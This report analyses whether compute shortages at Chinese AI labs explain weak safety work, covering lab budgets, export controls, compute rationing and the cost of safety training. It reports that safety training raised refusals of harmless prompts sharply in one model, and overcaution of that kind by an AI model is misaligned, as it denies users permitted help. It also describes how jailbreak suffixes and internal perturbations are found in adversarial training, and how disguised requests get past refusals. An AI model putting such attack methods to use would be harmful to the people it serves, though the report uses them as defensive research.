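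Final training runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai (about $27 million), 22.6% at MiniMax (about $32 million) and 9.6% at OpenAI (about $480 million). About 40% of MiniMax's amount was for Hailuo 02, a video model, though the estimate behind that share could be several times too high or too low. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, so these amounts include the safety training of released models. The rest of R&D compute spending includes testing and trial runs.

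These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation performed probably differ, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do through failed jobs and waiting between runs. The analysis also leaves out models that the companies sold to customers but did not release publicly, though Denain and Wu doubt that this changes much.

At $2.25 per chip-hour, Z.ai's budget would cover renting about 11,000 H800s all year, and MiniMax's about 7,000. Those are small fleets for companies that compete with OpenAI. But Z.ai's figure is already out of date. In September 2026, the Chinese news report *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Z.ai had begun raising $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, about 23 times its disclosed annual spending on R&D compute.

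### DeepSeek's leaked investor meeting

DeepSeek is privately held and took no outside investment until May 2026. In July, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors in that first funding round circulated online. The fullest version is *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* (roughly, "full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting").

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the text is authentic, and Bloomberg had not verified it. However, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments, which suggests that the text is not a complete fabrication. It has the garbled words and broken sentences of an automatic transcription, so some numbers may be wrong even if the meeting was real.

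In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He presumably means H100s or something close to them. More chips were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia. Huawei had also allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so these would add the equivalent of about 8,000 H100s. Liang says the big internet companies may each be getting well over 100,000 Huawei chips. He says these companies need the Huawei chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can buy what ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* translates as "noncompliant chips".

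Liang thinks the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters (weights) for each word they process, whereas the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. By his estimate, training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting the research that has to come first. By rated speed, 50,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 125,000 H100e, six times what DeepSeek had. His ratio of four Huawei chips to one GB300 is generous to Huawei, since other estimates for training are 8–10 to one.

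Liang gives several figures in quick succession for how far DeepSeek is behind, from six months to two years. Zhang settles on 12 to 18 months in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang also says that DeepSeek gets its results with a twentieth of the Americans' compute. If he means total chips, that overstates DeepSeek's share. On Epoch's figures, Google DeepMind had 50 to 125 times as many H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 as DeepSeek had in May 2026, though DeepMind's total includes chips that serve customers.

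Liang says that exploratory research at DeepSeek needs ideas and very few chips, while building and releasing models, and running experiments to make them more efficient, need a lot. DeepSeek picks the size of its models to fit the compute it has, and for some months it would have only enough for more experiments at its current scale. The company tries to keep assigned work to half of each researcher's time and lets them spend the other half on their own ideas, with compute if there is any to spare.

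Some of this supports the compute explanation. Liang attributes every difference between DeepSeek and its American rivals to compute. He includes differences in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less.

But two of Liang's other remarks suggest constraints other than compute. Asked about post-training, he says the main gap is in high-quality labelled data, and that the limit there is time, "不卡在钱上，也不卡在卡上" (neither money nor chips). He says half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He also says that better post-training could reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, but that this isn't a priority. So DeepSeek was leaving at least one known fault in its models' behaviour for later, and Liang doesn't mention chips as a reason.

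Safety training and safety testing do not come up in the transcript, and ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of advanced AI are never mentioned either. We should not read too much into this, because the investors had come to hear about revenue, chips and strategy, and none of them asked about safety. Still, Liang talked at length about matters with no obvious commercial point, such as overtime and the virtue of restraint, and he did not mention safety work when he listed what DeepSeek could not do for lack of compute.

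### Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance

There is no reliable public count of Moonshot's chips, only figures for the money it has raised. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that its latest funding round reached $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that would rent about 180,000 H100s for a year. Moonshot will certainly not spend all of it on renting chips, and may not find that many to rent, but it can afford far more compute than Z.ai or MiniMax could in 2025.

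Alibaba makes the Qwen models but is also a cloud company, with a lot of chips, many of which it rents out. ChinaTalk estimates that its chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but these are weak and come to only about 70,000 H100e. According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba was seeking about $10 billion from a share sale in September 2026 for AI infrastructure. It is not clear from these figures how much compute the Qwen team gets. Epoch has the same difficulty with Google, whose lab has access to only part of its parent's chips.

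ByteDance is in another class. Its plans for capital spending in 2026 have risen repeatedly:

- **December 2025:** 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), of which 85 billion was for AI processors, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*.
- **May 2026:** more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), as Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, first reported. Part of the increase reflected dearer memory chips, and a larger share of the budget was going to Chinese-made processors.
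- **September 2026:** up to $70 billion, more than double the 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, takes the $70 billion from a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources.

The $70 billion was under discussion, and ByteDance has not announced it. It would also pay for buildings, power, and the servers that run TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, so it isn't a budget for training models alone. It probably leaves out the data centres that ByteDance leases abroad, because ByteDance counts those leases as operating costs, according to Crypto News Navigator's *ByteDance plans $23 billion AI spending in 2026*, a weak source that repeats a press report. ChinaTalk's simulation treats a cluster ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, as the largest single unknown in China's overseas compute.

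ByteDance can pay for all this. It made a net profit of about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. That is about 90 times what Z.ai had spent on R&D compute in a year. In September ByteDance was arranging a $29.6 billion bank loan, which it had enlarged because the banks wanted to lend more than it had asked for, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

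### Too little money or too few chips?

Export controls cause a lab's compute shortage only if the lab has money for more chips but can't buy them at close to the world price.

ByteDance is the clearest example of a shortage caused by the controls. Its December plan included a trial order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each. At that price, the 85 billion yuan it had set aside for processors would have bought about 590,000 H200s, which together would have more computing power than all the foreign AI chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal imports. EqualOcean's sources said ByteDance would spend significantly more if it could buy H200s freely.

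MiniMax and Z.ai were mainly short of money, at least in the period their listing documents cover. If the controls had doubled the price Z.ai paid per chip-hour, OpenAI would have had 46 times Z.ai's R&D compute, and lifting the controls would have cut that to 23 times. The remaining 23-fold gap is a difference in spending. The controls may also have made it harder for Z.ai to raise money, since investors will pay less for a lab that might be unable to buy chips, but this is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

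DeepSeek has been short of both money and chips. The company was founded in 2023 and went about three years without outside investors, so its small budget was partly Liang's choice. After the funding round brought in 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), the difficulty was finding chips to buy. Liang said he would gladly spend it all on chips within six months, but that spending even 20 billion yuan by the end of the year would be an outstanding result for his purchasing team. He also said that all 50 billion would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for compute in 2026 alone, according to Epoch. Without the export controls, DeepSeek would have more chips but still far less compute than OpenAI.

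Until late 2026, a Chinese company with enough money could rent good chips abroad quite cheaply. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) describes a five-year deal for chips in South-East Asia at about $1.60 per chip-hour, an estimated 43% below the standard price for an H100. Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips the deal covers, and they may be inferior to the H100.

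A month later conditions were much tighter. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The US rule on overseas rentals came ten days after that report.

This timing weakens the compute explanation. The tests that revealed the safety shortfall date from September 2025 to October 2026, before the November rule. For most of that period, the controls mainly affected labs that wanted to own the best chips, and had less effect on labs willing to rent them. Z.ai and MiniMax rented nearly all their compute. If a shortage of compute held back safety work at those two labs, it was probably due mainly to small budgets and only partly to US export controls.

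The table gives the best available figure for each lab. The figures measure different things, so they show rough scale but can't be used to rank the labs precisely.

| Lab | Best available figure | Date | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million of R&D compute, or about 7,000 rented H800s | Year to September 2025 | High for the dollars; the chip count depends on an assumed price |
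| Z.ai | $216 million of R&D compute, or about 11,000 rented H800s | Year to June 2025 | High for the dollars, but leaves out its own hardware; probably far higher now |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 H100e, plus 16,000 Ascend 950s allocated | May 2026 | Low to medium: unconfirmed transcript |
| Moonshot | No chip count; $3.5 billion raised | Mid-2026 | Low as a guide to compute |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No chip count; about $10 billion sought for AI infrastructure | September 2026 | Low: press report about the whole group |
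| Tencent | 100,000 rented chips of unknown type | October 2026 | Low to medium: press report of one deal |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion of capital spending under discussion | September 2026 | Low to medium: anonymous sources, whole group, overseas leases probably excluded |
| OpenAI, for comparison | About $5 billion of R&D compute | 2024 | Medium: estimate by Epoch |

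## How labs divide scarce compute

When chips run short, a lab must decide which jobs to delay. The compute explanation holds only if labs delay safety work longer than other work.

### The jobs that compete for chips

Serving customers is the hardest job to interrupt. If a lab runs short of chips for this, users see error messages within seconds, and the paying ones may leave. A final training run is nearly as hard to stop, because it ties up much of a cluster for weeks and usually has a release date.

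Experiments, the small training runs in which researchers test an idea before committing a large run to it, are easier to postpone. A lab can delay any one of them, but if it delays too many, it will have little to add to its next model. Labs also use a lot of inference to make synthetic data, which is text, code and worked solutions that an existing model writes to train the next one.

Safety training and safety evaluation compete with all of these. They are easy to cut because nobody outside the lab notices at once if it skips a round of adversarial training, whereas customers can tell straight away when a model is slow. But many safety jobs are small enough to fit in easily. Cluster scheduling software commonly fills the gaps between large jobs with small ones, so an evaluation that needs 16 chips for a night may run while an experiment that needs 2,000 is still waiting.

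### What labs do when they run short

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the best-known account of rationing at a Chinese lab. Lin told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute and were devoting much of it to next-generation research. Qwen's team was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

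This share is hard to quantify. In eWeek's version, daily demand took "the vast majority of our compute", while Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) uses Bloomberg's translation, in which delivery "consumes most of our resources". "Most" could mean 55%, and "resources" could include engineers.

Lin also made clear that long-term research lost out at Qwen. Neither version mentions safety work. The split was partly Alibaba's choice, since a cloud company that sells computing decides how much of it to sell. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, treated it as a choice at the same conference and called for China to put more resources into basic research and fewer into deployment.

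On 16 November 2026, free users of DeepSeek's app and website ran into new limits, which DeepSeek attributed in on-screen notices to a lack of computing power. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some people used up their daily quota in less than two hours. The maximum length of a single input fell to about 40,000 characters, and users could no longer continue long conversations left idle for seven days, or in some cases 72 hours. DeepSeek has not published the rules or said when the limits will end.

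An earlier, much milder round of limits in May restricted rapid repeat requests and stopped free users from uploading files in one mode. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes these limits as mainly an attempt to stop people from running automated programs through the free service.

The November limits did not apply to customers of the paid API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. 冀 (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*, reports that V4.1 Flash's usage on OpenRouter grew from 15.8 trillion tokens in the week of 14 September to 59.2 trillion in the week to 15 November. Other companies' chips may have processed some of those tokens, because OpenRouter can send requests to any host that offers the model. But DeepSeek's own service was clearly under strain, with at least five partial failures from the start of October, including a five-hour one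 on 15 October.

The most likely cause of the caps is that demand grew faster than DeepSeek could add chips, and the export controls are one reason it could not add them faster. The US rule on overseas rentals did not cause the caps, because it came three days after them. Lack of money is not a good explanation either. 冀 cites press reports that DeepSeek closed a second funding round of 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $16 billion) in October, so the company must have resumed the round it suspended in July.

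Raising prices would not have freed many chips. According to the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May that doubling the API price would make little difference to how many tokens customers used. The transcript now has somewhat better support, because *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and vouched for the content.

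An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, the paid API and free chat. It chose to cut back free chat, which earns nothing. Liang had said in May that at one point the company did not want to keep those users. DeepSeek therefore had something other than safety work to cut, although safety work also earns nothing and could be cut for the same reason. If free chat used 2,000 chips, trimming it by a further 5% would free 100 chips, or about 72,000 chip-hours a month. A lab that still serves millions of people for free has enough compute for safety tests of that size but has decided to use it for something else.

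Chinese labs also respond to shortage by making each chip do more. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, largely out of necessity. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, attributes the shortage to limited capital as well as to export controls. Chan's examples include:

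- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token
- cheaper forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones
- quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers so that they take up less memory and need less arithmetic

All three also reduce the compute needed to run the same safety test questions. But labs can use the saved compute for other things, and DeepSeek seems to use it mainly to build larger models. Liang told the investors that lower costs would let the company train a larger model on the same chips.

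Labs also drop whole lines of work. DeepSeek does not make video or 3D models because Liang considers them irrelevant to general intelligence. He also said that everyone took up video generation after OpenAI released its video model Sora, and that the small companies later cut it, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). His claim about small companies is too sweeping, since MiniMax is fairly small and spent heavily on its Hailuo video model.

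Rationing is therefore known to have hurt long-term research at Qwen, free chat at DeepSeek and, if Liang is roughly right, video at some smaller labs. Cuts to safety work would be much harder to see, so the lack of known cuts is only weak evidence that none happened.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule and that Moonshot might have to release models half as often. Apart from the chip rule that had taken effect the week before, one cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

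*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In its account of Z.ai, the effects of chip curbs and distillation defences are fairly easy to separate. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said defences against distillation were part of the reason it had not. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the new chip rule could delay that until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

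So blocked distillation accounts for some of the existing delay, and the rule might cause further delay. The rule can hardly have caused much of the existing delay, because it was only a week old and data centres already serving Chinese companies had until February to get a licence. Nvidia's quota on overseas rentals to Chinese customers came a little earlier and may have contributed, but the Reuters sources do not mention it.

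Moonshot's case is more hypothetical. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The chip rule would cause that delay only in the worst case, because it allows licences and small rentals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has turned to those companies' models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. It has therefore lost its preferred sources of answers but still has others.

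When a lab distils another company's model, that company's chips produce the training answers. A lab that can no longer do this has to generate more synthetic data itself, often by having its own weaker model attempt each problem many times and keeping the attempts that succeed. Blocking distillation therefore increases the lab's own demand for compute, and some delays that seem to come from losing distillation may be caused by a shortage of chips.

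Neither delay is much direct evidence about safety work. But on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The shortage seems to have delayed the very large new model more than improvements to an existing one. Post-training, including any safety training, evidently continued.

Slower releases could make safety work easier to afford. Suppose testing each new model costs $10 million. A lab with two major releases a year spends $20 million on testing. If a compute shortage cuts that to one release, the lab spends $10 million, provided it does not replace the missing release with minor versions that need their own tests.

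### No lab has blamed compute for missing safety work

Searches in English and Chinese turned up many complaints about compute, but no statement from a lab, employee or official that a shortage had prevented safety work.

The closest evidence is Liang's remark that DeepSeek's team knows the direction and how to train, and that a lack of compute holds it back. If that is also true of safety training, it supports the compute explanation over a lack of know-how. But Liang was talking about building more capable models, so the remark is weak evidence about resisting jailbreaks.

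If compute were the main obstacle to safety work in China, somebody would probably have said so publicly by now, so the silence is moderate evidence against that explanation. It is only moderate because a lab has an obvious reason to keep quiet about tests it did not run, and its employees may fear for their jobs. But a lab criticised for weak safeguards could blame US export controls, and Chinese officials, who often object to the controls, could add that the controls make AI more dangerous. A leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team did complain publicly of struggling for compute, although OpenAI is free to buy any chip it can afford.

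### Three ways to share out a smaller budget

Without any lab's internal accounts, we can compare what three simple rules for dividing compute would imply, measuring compute in money.

Under a proportional rule, a lab spends a constant share of its compute budget on safety, say 2%. A lab with $5 billion, about what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, would spend $100 million on safety, and a lab with $200 million, roughly what Z.ai had, would spend $4 million. If the smaller budget fell by 10%, its safety spending would also fall by 10%, to $3.6 million.

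A decent safety programme has a fixed cost whatever the size of the lab, and a lab that doesn't pay it goes without one. If that cost is $10 million, it takes up 0.2% of a $5 billion budget and 5% of a $200 million one.

Under the residual rule, a lab first pays for everything it needs to stay competitive, and safety gets whatever is left. A lab with $200 million that needs $190 million to compete has $10 million for safety. A 10% cut leaves it with $180 million, which doesn't cover the competitive work, so safety gets nothing.

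| Rule | Safety spending on a $200 million budget | After a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (2%) | $4 million | $3.6 million |
| Fixed cost ($10 million) | $10 million, or 5% | $10 million, or 5.6%, unless the lab gives up the programme |
| Residual (other needs of $190 million) | $10 million | Nothing |

Only the fixed-cost and residual rules support the compute explanation. Under the proportional rule, a lab with less compute cuts safety work and everything else by the same share, so scarcity doesn't explain why it would neglect safety in particular. $4 million buys far fewer tests than $100 million, but the difference matters only if a small lab's model needs as many tests as a large lab's, in which case testing is a fixed cost.

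A fixed cost is plausible for at least some of the work. A set of 10,000 test questions is the same length for every lab, and attackers don't try less hard against a model because its developer has less money. But export controls explain little of the difference between the two labs in the example. Suppose the smaller lab would have had twice as much compute without the controls, worth $400 million. The $10 million programme would then take 2.5% of the total, still more than 12 times the larger lab's 0.2%. A 10% cut in the smaller lab's compute would raise the programme's share only from 5% to 5.6%, which is little reason to abandon a programme the lab cares about.

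Budget cuts reduce safety compute much more under the residual rule. If B is the lab's compute budget and N is what it needs to compete, safety gets B − N. A 1% cut in the budget then reduces safety compute by B ÷ (B − N) per cent, which is 20% in this example, and a 5% cut eliminates it. Under this version of the compute explanation, modest export controls could do great damage to safety.

But the residual rule rests on an assumption about incentives, that labs put safety last. If the lab put experiments last instead, the 10% cut would take $20 million from experiments and leave the safety programme unchanged. Explaining the safety shortfall with the residual rule therefore implies that labs care least about safety and that a compute shortage exposes this.

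N, the amount a lab needs to spend on compute to stay competitive, also isn't fixed. It depends on what rivals spend and tends to rise with the lab's own budget. If N were $190 million for every lab, then under the residual rule a lab with $5 billion would spend the remaining $4.81 billion, or 96% of its compute budget, on safety, and no lab does that. If Washington lifted the controls and every Chinese lab got 10% more compute, each might put the whole increase into a bigger model because the others were doing so. So even under the residual rule, more chips may not lead to more safety work.

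DeepSeek's habit of sizing its models to fit its chips suggests that the size of its models isn't fixed in advance. A lab that works this way can always free compute for a safety programme by training a slightly smaller model, but however many chips it has, it can also always use that compute to train a slightly larger one. Whether the safety programme gets the compute therefore depends on how much the lab wants the programme.

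### How other firms treat safety when money is tight

AI labs do not publish how they divide their compute, but economists have studied what ordinary companies do about safety when they are short of money. The best-known study is Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), which matched the accounts of American companies with government injury records for individual workplaces and found that injury rates increased with a company's debt. They also went up after a fall in cash flow and down after a rise.

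Debt and injuries could go together for other reasons, such as badly run companies having a lot of both. Cohn and Wardlaw tried to address this by looking at changes in cash flow caused by outside events rather than workplace conditions. They also found that a company's value drops substantially as its injury rate rises, so companies short of cash were cutting safety even though it was costly for them in the long run.

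Airlines show a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the relationship was stronger among the smaller carriers. This is a correlation over a long period in which the industry changed greatly, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the injury study.

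Pressure to meet a target can have the same effect as a shortage of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found that injury rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies with the higher injury rates had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. A lab rushing to release a model before a rival does is in a comparable position.

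Companies under pressure do let safety slip, which is some support for the claim that labs do too. But the studies measure injuries and accidents, not the share of the budget that goes to safety, so they don't show which of the three rules companies follow. Injuries could rise by 10% because a company eliminated its safety programme, or because it cut the programme by the same fraction as everything else. Still, an increase of 5 to 15% looks more like the result of trimming than of the total loss expected under the residual rule.

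When money was tight, companies in these studies gave up more safety where the consequences for them were smaller. In Caskey and Ozel's data, injuries rose more where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found something similar for pollution. American companies that had trouble raising money released more toxic chemicals, especially where regulators enforced the law weakly.

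Chinese AI labs probably have less to lose than these companies, whose injured workers are on company premises and may be entitled to compensation. If someone uses downloaded model weights to attack a hospital's computers, the victim may never find out which model was involved, and the developer is unlikely to pay. Evidence from other industries suggests that a shortage does the most damage to safety in this sort of setting.

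But the comparison fits some labs better than others. Z.ai and MiniMax were short of money in 2025, like the companies in these studies. DeepSeek at the end of 2026 has plenty of money but too few chips. A factory that is short of cash cannot easily pay for safety inspections, but DeepSeek could hire more people to study how its models fail, or pay an outside group to test the downloaded weights on the group's own hardware.

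## What safety training costs in compute

The compute needed to make a model safer depends on the method. Published figures range from six chip-hours for a small model to nearly a quarter more compute for every customer query.

The estimates below are all for a model with 40 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token), so that the methods can be compared. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion. The price is $2 per chip-hour on rented H800s, as DeepSeek assumed for R1, and the conversion from FLOP to dollars follows Denain and Wu's for Z.ai.

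### Fine-tuning on safe answers

The safety training method that uses the least compute is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their training examples also include an explanation of what is wrong with the request.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples for safety training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them took 45 minutes on eight A5000s, or six chip-hours. The A5000 is a workstation chip much weaker than the H800. They used the examples to train five small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Safety scores rose by an average of 40 percentage points, while reasoning scores fell by about one. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers to jailbreak prompts rose from 53% to 93%.

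Making the examples probably took more compute than training on them. The team gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. R1 answered all of these, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. Only 2,368 got full marks, and the team selected 1,000 of those for a balance of topics and sources. If R1's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, generating all 41,000 would take about 85 H800-hours, or $170, even at 1% utilization.

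*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 15,000 training examples, a third of them jailbreaks. The training reduced the harmfulness of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers from 0.73 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, when another model kept rewriting a harmful request until it got through. The trained model's general ability hardly changed.

But the RealSafe models also refused many more harmless requests. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless test prompts rose from 4.8% to 18.8%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 8.4% to 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight, which does not fairly describe the smaller model's. A lab would need more rounds of training to fix this before it could release such a model.

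Fine-tuning the 40-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of safe answers would cost a few hundred dollars:

1. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the run needs 6 × 40 billion × 500 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. An H800 at 25% utilization does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 135 chip-hours.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $270. Utilization of 15% would raise it to $450, and 35% would lower it to $190.

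Five hundred million tokens is half a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, far more than either team used. A cluster of 128 chips would finish training on them in about an hour. Any Chinese lab that can train a leading model has enough chips for this.

### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

In reinforcement learning for safety, a grader scores the model's own answers to harmful requests, so the model learns from its mistakes instead of copying good answers from another source. Developers hope this helps it better handle requests unlike any in its training data.

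Rewarding only refusal trains a model to refuse too much. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model score separately whether the reasoning checks for harm, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful along with the refusal. They applied the method to models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters and report better safety and fewer refusals of harmless requests than with earlier methods.

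Safety training used to take far less compute than pre-training. OpenAI reported in 2022 that fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it started from. Together they took under 2% as much compute as pre-training, and they were meant to make the model helpful as well as safe. Labs now do much more reinforcement learning, mostly to improve reasoning, so that percentage is out of date.

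DeepSeek gives newer figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Post-training took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000:

- 101,000 hours went on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor.
- 5,000 hours went on creating examples for fine-tuning.
- 41,000 hours went on R1 itself.

Safety was a small part of this. DeepSeek used 12,000 questions to test for harmlessness, alongside 66,000 on general helpfulness and others on mathematics, code and logic. Even if all the computing time spent on R1 itself had gone to safety, it would have cost $82,000. The total excludes the pre-training of the base model and some earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

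Now suppose a lab gave the 40-billion-parameter model 80 billion tokens of reinforcement learning for safety alone:

1. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, which makes 8. The run needs 8 × 40 billion × 80 billion = 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.
2. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. At 5% utilization, an H800 does about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 144,000 chip-hours.
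3. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $290,000, or 0.13% of the $216 million that Z.ai disclosed for a year of R&D compute.

A grader as large as the model would add about a quarter to this. But 80 billion tokens is a generous amount. With 16 answers per request and 2,000 tokens per answer, it would cover 2.5 million harmful requests, about 60 times as many as STAR-1 had left after removing duplicates. This hypothetical lab would use about as many chip-hours on safety as DeepSeek used for all of R1's post-training, including R1-Zero. The 20,000 H100-equivalents that DeepSeek reportedly had in May 2026 could do this work in about seven hours.

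### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei and Zhejiang University used 1,000 Ascend chips to safety-train the full-size R1, and released the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, in September 2025. DeepSeek had no apparent involvement, according to Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* (框架 means "framework") describes four stages: generating data, supervised safety training, safety reinforcement learning and evaluation. The training examples are in Chinese and English, are based on Chinese and foreign law and on "core values", and include safe reasoning as well as safe answers.

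They trained the model to refuse toxic speech, incitement to illegal activity and politically sensitive topics. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, counts 14 types of threat. Huawei tested the model itself and reported these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful or politically sensitive requests | Nearly 100% blocked |
| Requests disguised by role play, invented scenarios or encrypted code | About 40% blocked |
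| Overall safety score | 83%, which is 8 to 15% better than models such as the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B |
| Loss of general capability | Less than 1% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. If it is a simple average, about 70% of the questions must have been undisguised requests, and a test with more disguised ones would have given a much lower score. The result for disguised requests is more informative because DeepSeek's recent models already refuse most undisguised requests and fail mainly under attack.

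Huawei has not said how long the training took, so its total compute is unknown. A month on 1,000 chips would be 720,000 chip-hours. Even at the H800 price, which is probably too high for a weaker chip, that would cost $1.4 million, or 0.7% of Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute. A model with 671 billion weights needs well over a hundred chips just to fit in memory during training, however short the run, so the number of chips is a poor guide to the cost.

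R1-Safe is evidence that a university and a chipmaker could teach R1 to refuse blunt requests without any Nvidia chips. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also describes safety training of the full-size R1. Neither project shows that a Chinese lab could make such a model robust with a similar amount of compute. The political part of R1-Safe also fits the incentives explanation, since Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before release.

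### Adversarial training

Resistance to disguised requests usually takes adversarial training, and most of the extra compute goes into finding inputs that make the model misbehave.

One way is to search for harmful text. A program adds a string of characters to a request, works out which changes to the string would make the model more likely to comply, tries many of them, and repeats. The search is slow because the program can only replace one word with another and can't adjust a word slightly in a useful direction.

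The alternative, latent adversarial training, alters the model's internal representation of a request instead of its text. This representation consists of long lists of numbers. The training program shifts them slightly in whatever direction most encourages bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. Because the numbers can change by tiny amounts, the program can calculate an effective direction instead of guessing.

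He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared both approaches on an 8-billion-parameter model, along with a cheaper version of their own:

| Method | Trillion FLOP per training step | Attacks that succeeded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 97% |
| Searching for harmful text | 3,750 | 58% |
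| Perturbing the internal state | 167 | 2% |
| Their cheaper version of the latter | 140 | 15% |

Perturbing the internal state used less than a twentieth of the compute that searching for text did, and it worked far better. But the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so the success rates may not carry over to human attacks on a chatbot. The compute savings were also lower on two smaller models, where the text search used only five or six times as much compute as perturbation.

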